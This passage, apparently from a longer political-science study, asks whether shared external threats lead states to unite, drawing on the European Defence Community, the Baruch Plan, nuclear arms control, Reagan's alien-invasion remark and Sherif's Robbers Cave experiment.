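Doubt can also have a different effect. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, examine two allies who face an outsider and might end up fighting each other as well. The three players' resources add up to 1, and each decides how much to spend on fighting. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all military spending. The winners take whatever the loser did not spend, and allies divide it in proportion to their military contributions. If the outsider's share of resources is *w* and the probability that the allies fall out is *v*, the allies together spend

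(1/9) × (1 + *K*)², where *K* = *w* + *v* × (1 − *w*).

Suppose that each player has a third of the resources. If the allies trust each other completely, *K* is 1/3, they spend 0.198 between them, and they have a 44 per cent chance of winning. If there is an even chance that they will quarrel, *K* rises to 2/3, they spend 0.309, and their chance of winning rises to 56 per cent. The outsider spends 0.247 in both cases. Allies who trust each other each leave some of the work to the other. An ally that fears its partner can't safely do that, because it would have the smaller army if they quarrelled.

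Distrust has the largest effect on the weaker ally. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the stronger ally has 0.46 of the resources, the weaker 0.29 and the outsider 0.25. With complete trust, their equations imply that the weaker ally devotes only about 1 per cent of its resources to fighting and the stronger one about 37 per cent. With an even chance of a quarrel, the weaker ally devotes 44.7 per cent and the stronger one 35 per cent. Some distrust can benefit both allies. In the example with three equal players, each ally is better off than under complete trust as long as the chance of a quarrel is below one half.

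Niou and Zeigler suggest that this explains why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defence budgets as they became less sure that the United States and NATO would defend them against Russia. The example fits the model only loosely, because the Baltic states feared that their allies would fail to help them, not that their allies would attack them. The model also leaves out federation, but it shows how a government that doubts its allies may arm itself instead of seeking a closer union.

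### A European army on paper

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, Western European governments feared that the Soviet Union might attempt something similar in divided Germany. Ten European states had already founded NATO with the United States and Canada in 1949. In September 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the allies that they needed German soldiers. This alarmed the French, whose country German armies had invaded three times in 75 years. In a poll that October, 51 per cent of French people opposed including German units even in a European army, and 21 per cent were in favour. The figures come from a 2012 debate between Krotz, Maher and colleagues in *International Security* on the causes of European integration.

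The French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a compromise on 24 October. Under the Pleven Plan, Germans would serve in the smallest workable units of a European army under a European defence minister. West Germany would have no army of its own, while France and the other members could keep some national forces. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted equal treatment, and the negotiators spent the next year and a half working towards it.

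On 27 May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to establish the European Defence Community. National units of about 13,000 men would serve together in multinational corps, with a common uniform and budget. A nine-member commissariat would run the army, and NATO's supreme commander would lead it in wartime. Members could keep separate forces only for limited purposes, such as defending their colonies.

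The treaty also called for a plan for a permanent political structure, either federal or confederal. Without waiting for ratification, the six foreign ministers asked a parliamentary assembly to draft one. In March 1953, within a week of Stalin's death, the assembly adopted its plan for a European Political Community. The Community would have had a directly elected lower house, a senate chosen by national parliaments, an executive and a court, and it would have taken over the common army. This design was close to a federation, though member governments would have kept most of their control over taxes and foreign policy.

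West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had ratified the defence treaty by the spring of 1954, and Italy was waiting for France. But successive French governments had put off a vote they expected to lose. Stalin's successors seemed less threatening than he had, and the Korean War had ended in an armistice in July 1953. Many deputies also feared that Germans would dominate the European army while French troops were fighting a colonial war in Indochina. In August 1954 a new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other five governments to change the treaty, and they refused. On 30 August the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end the debate without considering the treaty further. The vote ended both the Defence Community and the plan for a political community.

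The easing of tension after Stalin's death probably made it easier to vote no, but it does not fully explain why the union failed. French voters had already disliked the idea in October 1950, when fear of a Soviet attack was close to its height. Nearly a third of the deputies who voted against the treaty were Communists or their allies, who did not regard the Soviet Union as an enemy. In December 1954 the same Assembly narrowly agreed to let West Germany have an army of its own inside NATO, so a majority evidently still thought the Soviet threat serious enough to justify arming the Germans.

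### What American troops changed

Under the agreements of October 1954, West Germany joined NATO the following year. It placed its new army under NATO command and promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent, and the United States had more than 300,000 troops in Europe by the mid-1950s. American soldiers in Germany would have been fighting from the first day of a Soviet invasion, so the United States could not easily have stayed out. Their presence also reassured France that West Germany was being watched.

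In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, the troops made the alliance stable, and the six could get most of the protection the Defence Community had offered without giving up their armies. Norrin Ripsman, who contributed to the debate in *International Security*, notes that French military leaders had considered German rearmament essential since 1948. France's politicians delayed it for six years, until they had a firm American commitment.

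A European army might also have weakened the alliance. In the same debate, Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine argue that the six could not have balanced the Soviet Union alone, and that a successful Defence Community might have encouraged the Americans to go home. This was a realistic worry, since President Eisenhower thought American troops could leave within four to eight years. France might then have faced a rearmed Germany and the Soviet Union without American troops in Europe. Neither model described above allows for the possibility that trying to unite could drive away a powerful ally. This possibility helps explain why France rejected the European army it had proposed.

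### Did Soviet power create the European Union?

The six had more success with economic integration. They agreed to pool their coal and steel industries in 1951 and to create a common market in 1957. Rosato (2011), in *Europe's Troubles*, attributes these steps to the overwhelming power of the Soviet Union. He argues that states facing a strong enemy usually just cooperate, but if the enemy is strong enough, they need a more efficient coalition and consider integration, which means handing part of their sovereignty to a central body. "Nations consider real unification only when their very survival is at stake," he writes in *A Bleak Future for the European Project*, a summary of his argument published by the Belfer Center. In his account, Western Europeans began to build a single economy because they feared that the Americans would eventually leave and knew that military strength depended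 on economic strength.

Rosato's theory has trouble explaining why states that feared a Soviet attack merged their coal industries but not their armies. He replies that France was unwilling to give up military sovereignty while American troops remained. He adds that governments could have combined their forces quickly in an emergency, whereas a common economy takes years to build. Moravcsik (2013), in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, calls the argument about speed original but unsupported. He says that Rosato's book *Europe United* cites no leader's statement or policy document showing that anyone reasoned this way.

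Britain's refusal to join is another difficulty. Rosato says that the English Channel made Britain safer than its neighbours, so it could leave them to do the balancing. This resembles Parent's argument about states that shelter behind others. But Rosato says Britain could do this because the Six had about as much economic power as the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Elsewhere in the same reply to critics, he says that the Soviet Union had roughly a two-to-one military and economic advantage over the Six throughout the Cold War. He may be using different measures, but the two claims seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether integration was enough to balance the Soviet Union.

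Economic historians start from what governments and industries expected to gain. Alan Milward argued that France proposed the coal and steel community mainly to save its plan for economic modernisation. Moravcsik also puts economic interests first but does not dismiss security. In an earlier book he studied 15 cases in which a national government took part in a major European negotiation. Geopolitical or related ideological motives had an important influence in seven, and in three they fundamentally changed the outcome.

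West Germany's part in creating the common market was one of those three. Moravcsik thinks the country would have preferred a looser free trade area if Adenauer had not wanted to tie it to the West. In 1955 Adenauer himself favoured new agreements on atomic power, energy or transport, under strong central institutions, but he switched to the customs union that business leaders wanted within hours of their threatening to withdraw their support. The Soviet threat influenced the kind of market the Six created, but on this evidence it was not the main reason they created one.

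Moravcsik has a stake in the dispute, because Rosato's book attacks his work, but he gives specific reasons to distrust the book. He picked several dozen citations that looked doubtful, checked them, and concluded that nearly half seriously misrepresented their sources. In one case, Rosato cited a German document as evidence that big business opposed a customs union, but the document recorded the main employers' association supporting one.

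Others say the six were more afraid of Germany than of the Soviet Union. Krotz and colleagues quote the French declaration of 1950 that launched the coal and steel plan, which aimed to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable but materially impossible". Rosato answers that France could have restrained Germany with a punitive treaty or international control of its heavy industry, without giving up any sovereignty. His objection is fair, but a punitive policy was hard to sustain because the United States wanted West Germany to recover quickly. If fear of Germany was the stronger motive, the case resembles Hamilton's argument in *The Federalist* that states should unite to avoid fighting one another.

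### Deeper integration without a Soviet threat

European leaders agreed on the Maastricht treaty in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The treaty created the European Union and committed most of its members to a single currency. Over the next decade, eleven and then twelve states gave up their national currencies, though no powerful enemy was pushing them to. Several of Rosato's critics think the main reason was German reunification, because France wanted to bind a larger Germany more tightly to its neighbours.

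Rosato notes that plans for a common currency dated from the 1980s and says they survived in the 1990s because Europe was prosperous. He expected the economic union to weaken when times got harder. According to the publisher's summary of his book, the union would probably become "a shadow of its former self". Britain left the EU in 2020, but the single market survived, and Croatia and Bulgaria have since adopted the euro. He was more accurate in predicting that Europeans would not form a political or military union without a major adversary.

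Riker's prediction about Europe has a similar record. It still stands if a federation has to be one state, but the single currency counts against his dismissal of economic motives, because governments gave up a major power for reasons that had little to do with an outside enemy. Sheetz and Haine also point out that Western Europe did not merge its armies either during the Soviet threat or after it disappeared, so the threat alone cannot explain why the armies stayed separate.

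Niou and Ordeshook could reply that NATO was available throughout. A better test of their argument would be a period in which Europe faced a serious threat and had reason to doubt its main ally.

### Loans, weapons and proposals since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provided the threat. At first it strengthened NATO, which Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Doubts about American protection grew after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. *Forging European Strategic Unity* (2026), from the Swedish policy institute SIEPS, argues that American retrenchment from Ukraine showed that neither NATO nor the EU could give Europe the strategic cohesion it needed.

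The EU's largest joint response has been Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a loan scheme that member governments adopted on 27 May 2025, according to the European Commission's *SAFE*. It offers €150 billion, mainly for governments to buy ammunition, missiles, air defences and ground combat systems together. It is part of a wider plan that the Commission hopes will unlock more than €800 billion of defence investment. France received its first payment on 4 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU injects €2.3b into France’s defence as first step in €15b plan* (2026). The payment was €2.3 billion, or 15 per cent of France's €15 billion allocation.

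The loans show how unevenly European governments feel the danger. Poland, which borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, is eligible for almost €44 billion (Kliszcz, 2026, *Poland to submit first application for EU defense loan funds*), or 29 per cent of the scheme. Latvia's allocation is €3.5 billion (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU defence funding begins as Bulgaria and Latvia receive €1b boost*), or about €1,900 per person, compared with roughly €220 per person in France. Borrowing costs matter as well as distance from Russia. Germany did not ask for a loan because it can borrow more cheaply by itself.

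Some governments asked for less than the Commission had expected, and in October 2026 it opened a second round of SAFE loans worth €21.3 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). By 2 December nine states had requested €12.1 billion, or 57 per cent of the money on offer. About three-quarters of that would strengthen their own defences, and the rest would pay for cooperation with Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan*, 2026).

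So far this looks more like Niou and Zeigler's model than Niou and Ordeshook's. European governments have become less sure of their main ally and have responded chiefly by spending more on their own forces. The EU borrows the money for SAFE, but each government must repay its loan and owns the weapons it buys. The Defence Community, by contrast, would have had a common budget and a common army.

A leaked Commission draft from autumn 2026 suggested that the EU's defence goals for the end of the decade were at risk despite record spending, according to Euronews' *Europe’s rearmament faces a reality check, leaked EU document reveals* (2026). In *A blueprint for a European Defence Union*, written for the pan-European party Volt, van Lanschot blames fragmentation, saying that 27 separate national efforts add up to far less than they should. He notes that NATO's European members have two million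 military personnel and spend almost €500 billion a year.

Defenders of Riker and Rosato could also use those figures to explain the lack of a federation. Europe as a whole spends far more on defence than Russia, so the danger may not be great enough to make governments give up their armies. This is plausible, but neither Riker nor Rosato said in advance how large a threat has to be.

There are many proposals for closer union. In October 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for a "pragmatic federalism" in which groups of willing countries would move ahead in particular fields without waiting for the rest. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European Security Council, an emergency protocol and a fund or other instrument for key military support capabilities. According to Großwald's *Von der Leyen Proposes a European Article 4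 and a Security Council* (2026), she gave no date or legal basis for any of them. The Swedish institute's analysis also recommends a security council to complement NATO and the EU. Such a council could help governments act together, but it would leave their armies under national control.

### Who commands the armies

No EU member had transferred command of its armed forces to the Union by December 2026. Rossa observes in *Verteidigungspolitische Integration am Scheideweg* (2026), an article on a German constitutional law blog, that every recent measure has stopped short of integrating them. Several members had just blocked a defence initiative from the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. Rossa thinks constitutional limits on integration would allow a European army, but that governments lack the political will to create one. bankingnews.gr's *European Army* (2026) gives more weight to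 legal obstacles, national powers over defence and likely objections within NATO. Rossa's explanation is more convincing, because governments that wanted a common army could negotiate a new treaty, as six did in 1952.

Some states have linked their forces more closely outside the EU's institutions. Since 2023 all three of the Dutch army's combat brigades have belonged to German divisions, and some German soldiers serve under Dutch commanders. The Dutch government still decides whether its brigades go to war, and it can withdraw them. NATO commanders likewise direct national forces only after governments agree to provide them.

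European governments signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, less than two years after the Korean War began. They have signed nothing comparable in the almost five years since Russia invaded Ukraine, although this war is much closer and they trust the United States less. One likely reason is that France proposed the 1950s army to prevent West Germany from having its own. Germany has had an army since 1955, and in 2026 its neighbours mostly want that army to be stronger.

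## Atomic weapons and the failure of international control in 1946

The Ottomans, Israel and the Soviet Union each threatened only some states. In 1945 governments faced for the first time a danger to all states from a technology they had built themselves. American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and in June 1946 the United States offered to hand the technology to an international authority. The offer had failed by the end of the year.

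### A danger without an enemy

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, whose countries had worked together on the bomb, published their case for international control of atomic weapons. They argued that the weapons were destructive on a new scale, that there could be no adequate defence against them, and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. If all three claims are true, every government depends on the restraint of others for its safety, because it can neither protect its cities nor stop other countries from learning how to destroy them.

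In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle disputes between nations by judicial decision and have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Henry Stimson, the secretary of war when the United States dropped the atomic bombs, was vaguer about the remedy but just as sure that there must never be another war. "There is no other choice," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Yoder's *The United World Federalists*. Yoder also reports a 1946 Gallup poll of Americans in which 52 per cent wanted their country to help abolish national armed forces and leave an international police force to keep the peace, while 24 per cent were opposed.

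This argument is closer to Hamilton's in 1787 than to Jay's. Humanity had no foreign power to fear, but states had good reason to fear one another as long as no higher authority governed them. Riker's 1975 version of his theory counts internal threats, so the bomb could in principle have been the significant threat he thought a world federation would need.

### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The leading scientist among them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had headed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war. In under eight weeks they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,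 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants first tried to design a treaty under which countries would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept their word. They concluded unanimously that this could not work. Much of the process is the same for making power station fuel and bomb material. A country could therefore go most of the way to a bomb legally, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions.

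The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, who might be hiding new discoveries. Barnard and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot look intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on. They cite an estimate that one plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Few able scientists would want the job. Governments would know the checks were weak and would suspect one another of cheating, and this suspicion would be a strong reason to start a secret programme.

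The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority, linked to the United Nations, would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and could run research reactors and some power reactors. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's plants.

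Inspectors would then no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would have a large lead.

The plan came nowhere near merging states, but in its own field the Authority would have been stronger than the American Congress of the 1780s. Congress had to ask the states for what it needed, while the Authority would have owned the mines and employed the engineers. It would have had the final say on atomic energy, as a federal government does on the matters assigned to it, and left everything else to its members.

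Some of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium so that they could fuel a reactor but not easily be made to explode. This is not technically possible, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than experts had believed, which had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). Even if every government had accepted the plan, it would soon have needed major changes.

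### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, so he wrote his own proposal. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added penalties and specified when the United States would disarm.

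The consultants had relied mainly on early warning. If a government seized a plant or opened a mine, the others would have time to respond as they saw fit. Baruch wanted the treaty to lay down "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council, which included the Soviet Union, from using their veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

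The consultants had also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch answered that it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits while the Americans still had their weapons. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe).

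Wallace and Acheson also thought the veto clause was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and the clause could not make them fight if they were unwilling. Baruch still made the clause his main demand and left himself little room to compromise.

The Philadelphia delegates had dealt with a similar obstacle in 1787 by letting nine states go ahead without the other four. That could not work for atomic weapons, because an authority without the Soviet Union would have left out the country most likely to build the next bomb. Under Baruch's final text, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in December in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, the system would therefore start only when all the countries essential to its success had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union would have lost its veto over punishments but could still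 have stopped the scheme by staying out.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would have had to destroy them without a reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

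The Soviet position shifted a little during the talks, although *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, calls them a debate in name only, in which neither side budged. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told Stalin in November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Stalin let him add permanent control with special inspection bodies to the proposals. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and would not have owned any mines or plants.

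On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted Baruch's recommendations by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the vote as a triumph for the American plan and the veto as the only major disagreement, but the American and Soviet governments had also not agreed on when the United States would disarm. The Commission could only advise the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

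### Why the danger did not unite them

Parent's theory explains part of the failure, because the threat was not symmetrical. In 1946 the United States could destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. Americans could expect to become equally vulnerable eventually, but many officials thought this would take a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon.

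Each government also saw the other as a more immediate danger than the bomb. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and counted on atomic weapons to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Soviet leaders worried that foreign inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice. The kings of Iraq and Jordan made a similar judgement in 1958, when they formed a union against Nasser rather than with him against Israel.

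Even governments that would both prefer a world without the bomb may refuse to give it up first. In an invented example, a government values a world in which neither side has the bomb at 100 and a world in which both have it at 60. Having the bomb alone is worth 80, and facing it alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side will keep an agreement, the government does better by keeping it only if

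100 × *p* > 80 × *p* + 60 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 75 per cent. Now suppose that people become much more afraid of an arms race, so that a world in which both sides have the bomb is worth only 20. The government then needs to be only 50 per cent sure of its rival. Shared fear makes agreement easier, but it does not remove the need for trust, and in 1946 there was very little.

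The example also assumes that a government would rather see the bomb disappear than have it alone. If sole possession were worth 110, no amount of trust would be enough, because the government would want to cheat even if it were certain that its rival would not. The American government may have had roughly this preference. Some of its officials called the bomb "the winning weapon" and expected it to give them influence in every other dispute. A state that feared atomic bombs could make itself stronger by building them, whereas the Ottoman army was of no benefit to the states that feared it.

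The leaders may also have been less frightened than the scientists and the public. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. Supporters of the common-enemy argument could therefore say that 1946 was not a fair test. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to dangers that frighten the people who can sign treaties, and that do so before those people have committed themselves to the weapon.

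### Was it ever a serious offer?

Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch meant his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They do not go that far about Baruch's motives, but they conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer described Baruch's plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

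The consultants seem to have been sincere, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that they believed their plan could work. The doubts about American motives apply mostly to what happened after Baruch took over. Even with his version, Truman would have had to honour the offer or publicly withdraw it if Stalin had accepted.

A more generous offer would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, in a remark quoted by the Wilson Center, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that international control could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or a more accommodating Soviet leadership.

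If neither the American nor the Soviet government meant what it said, we can learn little from the talks about whether an international authority could have controlled atomic energy. The talks are still evidence against the idea that shared danger makes states unite, because the two most important governments knew about the danger and chose not to try.

Some people were willing to use force instead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had also called for the United States to threaten war, as part of a plan for world peace. The American government rejected preventive war, partly because the public was tired of fighting. After the Soviet test in August 1949, any such threat risked atomic retaliation.

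### Deudney's nuclear argument

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney extended to the whole world a lesson he had drawn from the American founding, that people are safe only if they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy. He argues that the size of the area that needs a common government depends on how much harm its inhabitants can do to one another, which changes with technology. In 1787 armies could march from one American state to the next but could not easily cross the Atlantic. With nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, people in any two parts of the world can do each other unbearable harm within an hour.

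For Deudney, the threat is now anarchy itself rather than any particular enemy. Even if every government were replaced by a friendlier one, the weapons would still exist, and an accident or a misjudged crisis could still set them off. Deudney concludes that security now requires a "mutually restraining world government".

He doesn't expect such a government to form by conquest, as most large states did, because a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its conqueror. He favours deep arms control over a world state with its own army, which might become a tyranny that nobody could escape. Under deep arms control, governments would bind one another and make the weapons harder for anyone to use. The Atomic Development Authority, with its limited powers and its plants spread among many countries, would have been a step in that direction.

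Many strategists reply that nuclear weapons have made anarchy safer. When each side can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the other, neither has a reason to start a war, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since 1945. The record is encouraging but short, and it includes several false alarms. Deudney's argument requires only a small yearly risk. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be about 63 per cent.

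A harder problem for Deudney is that states may need a common government and still not form one. Riker would ask which politicians would gain from the deal, and in 1946 the leaders who had to accept it expected to lose power. Deudney does not clearly explain how separate nuclear states would come to form the union he recommends. Critics who share his diagnosis also doubt that mutual restraint would hold without a central power to enforce it, much as the consultants doubted that promises and inspection would be enough.

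### What fear achieved after Cuba

The two governments came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then both sides had nuclear weapons that could reach the other's cities, so they shared the danger far more evenly than in 1946. At the height of the crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and translate a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Within a year, the two countries' leaders had made two agreements.

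In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which became known as the hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so that leaders would have written messages and time to think. The two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their navies in the Mediterranean were doing.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had argued for years about inspections to detect underground tests. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. They settled the matter by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors or take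 the other's word.

These agreements worked because the members had an interest in keeping them even without anyone to enforce them, which is also how Niou and Ordeshook explain stable alliances. A government gained nothing by cutting the hotline. If its rival resumed testing in the atmosphere, it would soon find out and could do the same. In 1946, by contrast, the side that complied first might have lost its only protection.

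The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more ambitious. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that they keep this promise. Summerscales calls the agency a weaker version of the authority Baruch had proposed, since it regulates and oversees nuclear work without owning the materials.

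The Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspecting plants that governments own, a method that the consultants of 1946 had said could not provide security. They were too pessimistic. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2026. The treaty is only part of the reason, because West Germany, Japan and other countries that could have built a bomb also had American protection.

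The superpowers had a selfish reason to agree on this treaty as well. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. In that respect they behaved like ordinary rivals cooperating against a third party. France and China, which had their own weapons, did not join until 1992.

None of these agreements gave a common body control over any warheads. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached well over 50,000. Members of the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if they decide their supreme interests are in danger. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

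## A common enemy for all humanity: the alien invasion argument, group experiments and the pandemic

The American president Ronald Reagan first met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Two weeks later he told pupils at a Maryland high school about one of their private talks. According to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1985), he had asked Gorbachev to think how easy their task would be if a species from another planet suddenly threatened the world. "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries," he told the pupils.

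Reagan returned to the idea at the United Nations in September 1987, suggesting that humanity might need "some outside, universal threat" to recognise what it had in common (Reagan Library, 1987). He then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, and identified war as that force. Earlier in the speech, he had told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan and told Nicaragua's government to shut down its "military machine".

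Gorbachev remembered the Geneva conversation differently. In his account, quoted by the website We Are The Mighty, Reagan asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev replied, "No doubt about it," and Reagan promised the same. The two men agreed to an alliance in this account, while in Reagan's they imagined people discovering that they were all human, and neither account includes a common government.

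To get from Reagan's remark to political unification, the argument needs three premises:

- Danger from outside makes the members of a group set aside their quarrels.
- Humanity as a whole can be a group of this kind.
- Governments whose people have set aside their quarrels will create lasting common institutions.

If all three are true, an enemy of the whole human race would bring states together. People have proposed several other threats in place of Reagan's aliens. Brit proposes artificial intelligence in *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*

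### When outside conflict binds a group

The belief that fear of outsiders keeps the peace at home is ancient. The National Interest's *Does America Need an Enemy?* cites the Roman historian Sallust, who blamed Rome's civil strife on the destruction of its enemy Carthage, which left Romans with no one to fear. In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued more generally that conflict with outsiders strengthens a group's cohesion and concentrates power at its centre. He gave Switzerland's fight against Austria and the American war of independence as examples. Both examples are weaker than they look, because the Swiss remained a league for five centuries and the Americans formed their federal government in peacetime.

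In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions to Simmel's claim. Members must already regard the group as worth preserving, and they must believe that the enemy threatens all of them. Otherwise, Coser expected outside conflict to break the group apart. In 1940, for example, the German advance brought Britain's rival parties into a coalition, while France, where politics had been far more bitter, abolished its republic within weeks of surrendering. The comparison is rough because France had also lost its army.

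Later research broadly supports Simmel's view of groups that already exist. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of that research, links conflict between groups to emotional bonds and self-sacrifice within them, and to stereotypes about outsiders.

Coser's conditions are a serious problem for the argument about aliens. A nation under attack already has a government, an army and people who think of themselves as its citizens. Humanity has no common government or army and perhaps only a weak sense of common citizenship, and a common threat may not create them. The most relevant evidence would come from groups that begin as enemies and then face a common problem.

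### The Rattlers and the Eagles

In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born psychologist who hoped to learn how nations could make peace, ran an experiment of this kind at a boys' camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, 1961). The researchers chose well-adjusted boys of 11 or 12 who had never met, and divided them into two groups. The boys thought they were at an ordinary summer camp. The groups called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and by the end the Rattlers had 11 members and the Eagles 9.

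After each group had spent time by itself, the staff set them against each other in a tournament, with pocket knives as prizes. According to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the Eagles burned part of the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers stole a pair of jeans from the Eagles' leader, painted "The Last of the Eagles" on them and carried them as a flag. When the researchers asked the boys to name their friends, only 6.4 per cent of the Rattlers' choices were Eagles, and 7.5 per cent of the Eagles' choices were Rattlers.

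The staff then tried to reconcile the groups. Shared meals, films and fireworks didn't help, and at one lunch the groups threw mashed potato at each other. So the staff invented problems that neither group could solve alone, which Sherif called superordinate goals. They secretly blocked the water supply, and boys from both groups took turns trying to clear the tap. The staff also announced that a film would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. One boy from each group proposed that his own group pay nothing, but they settled on $3.50 from each group. On a trip to a lake, the truck meant to fetch lunch would not start, and the boys pulled it with their tug-of-war rope.

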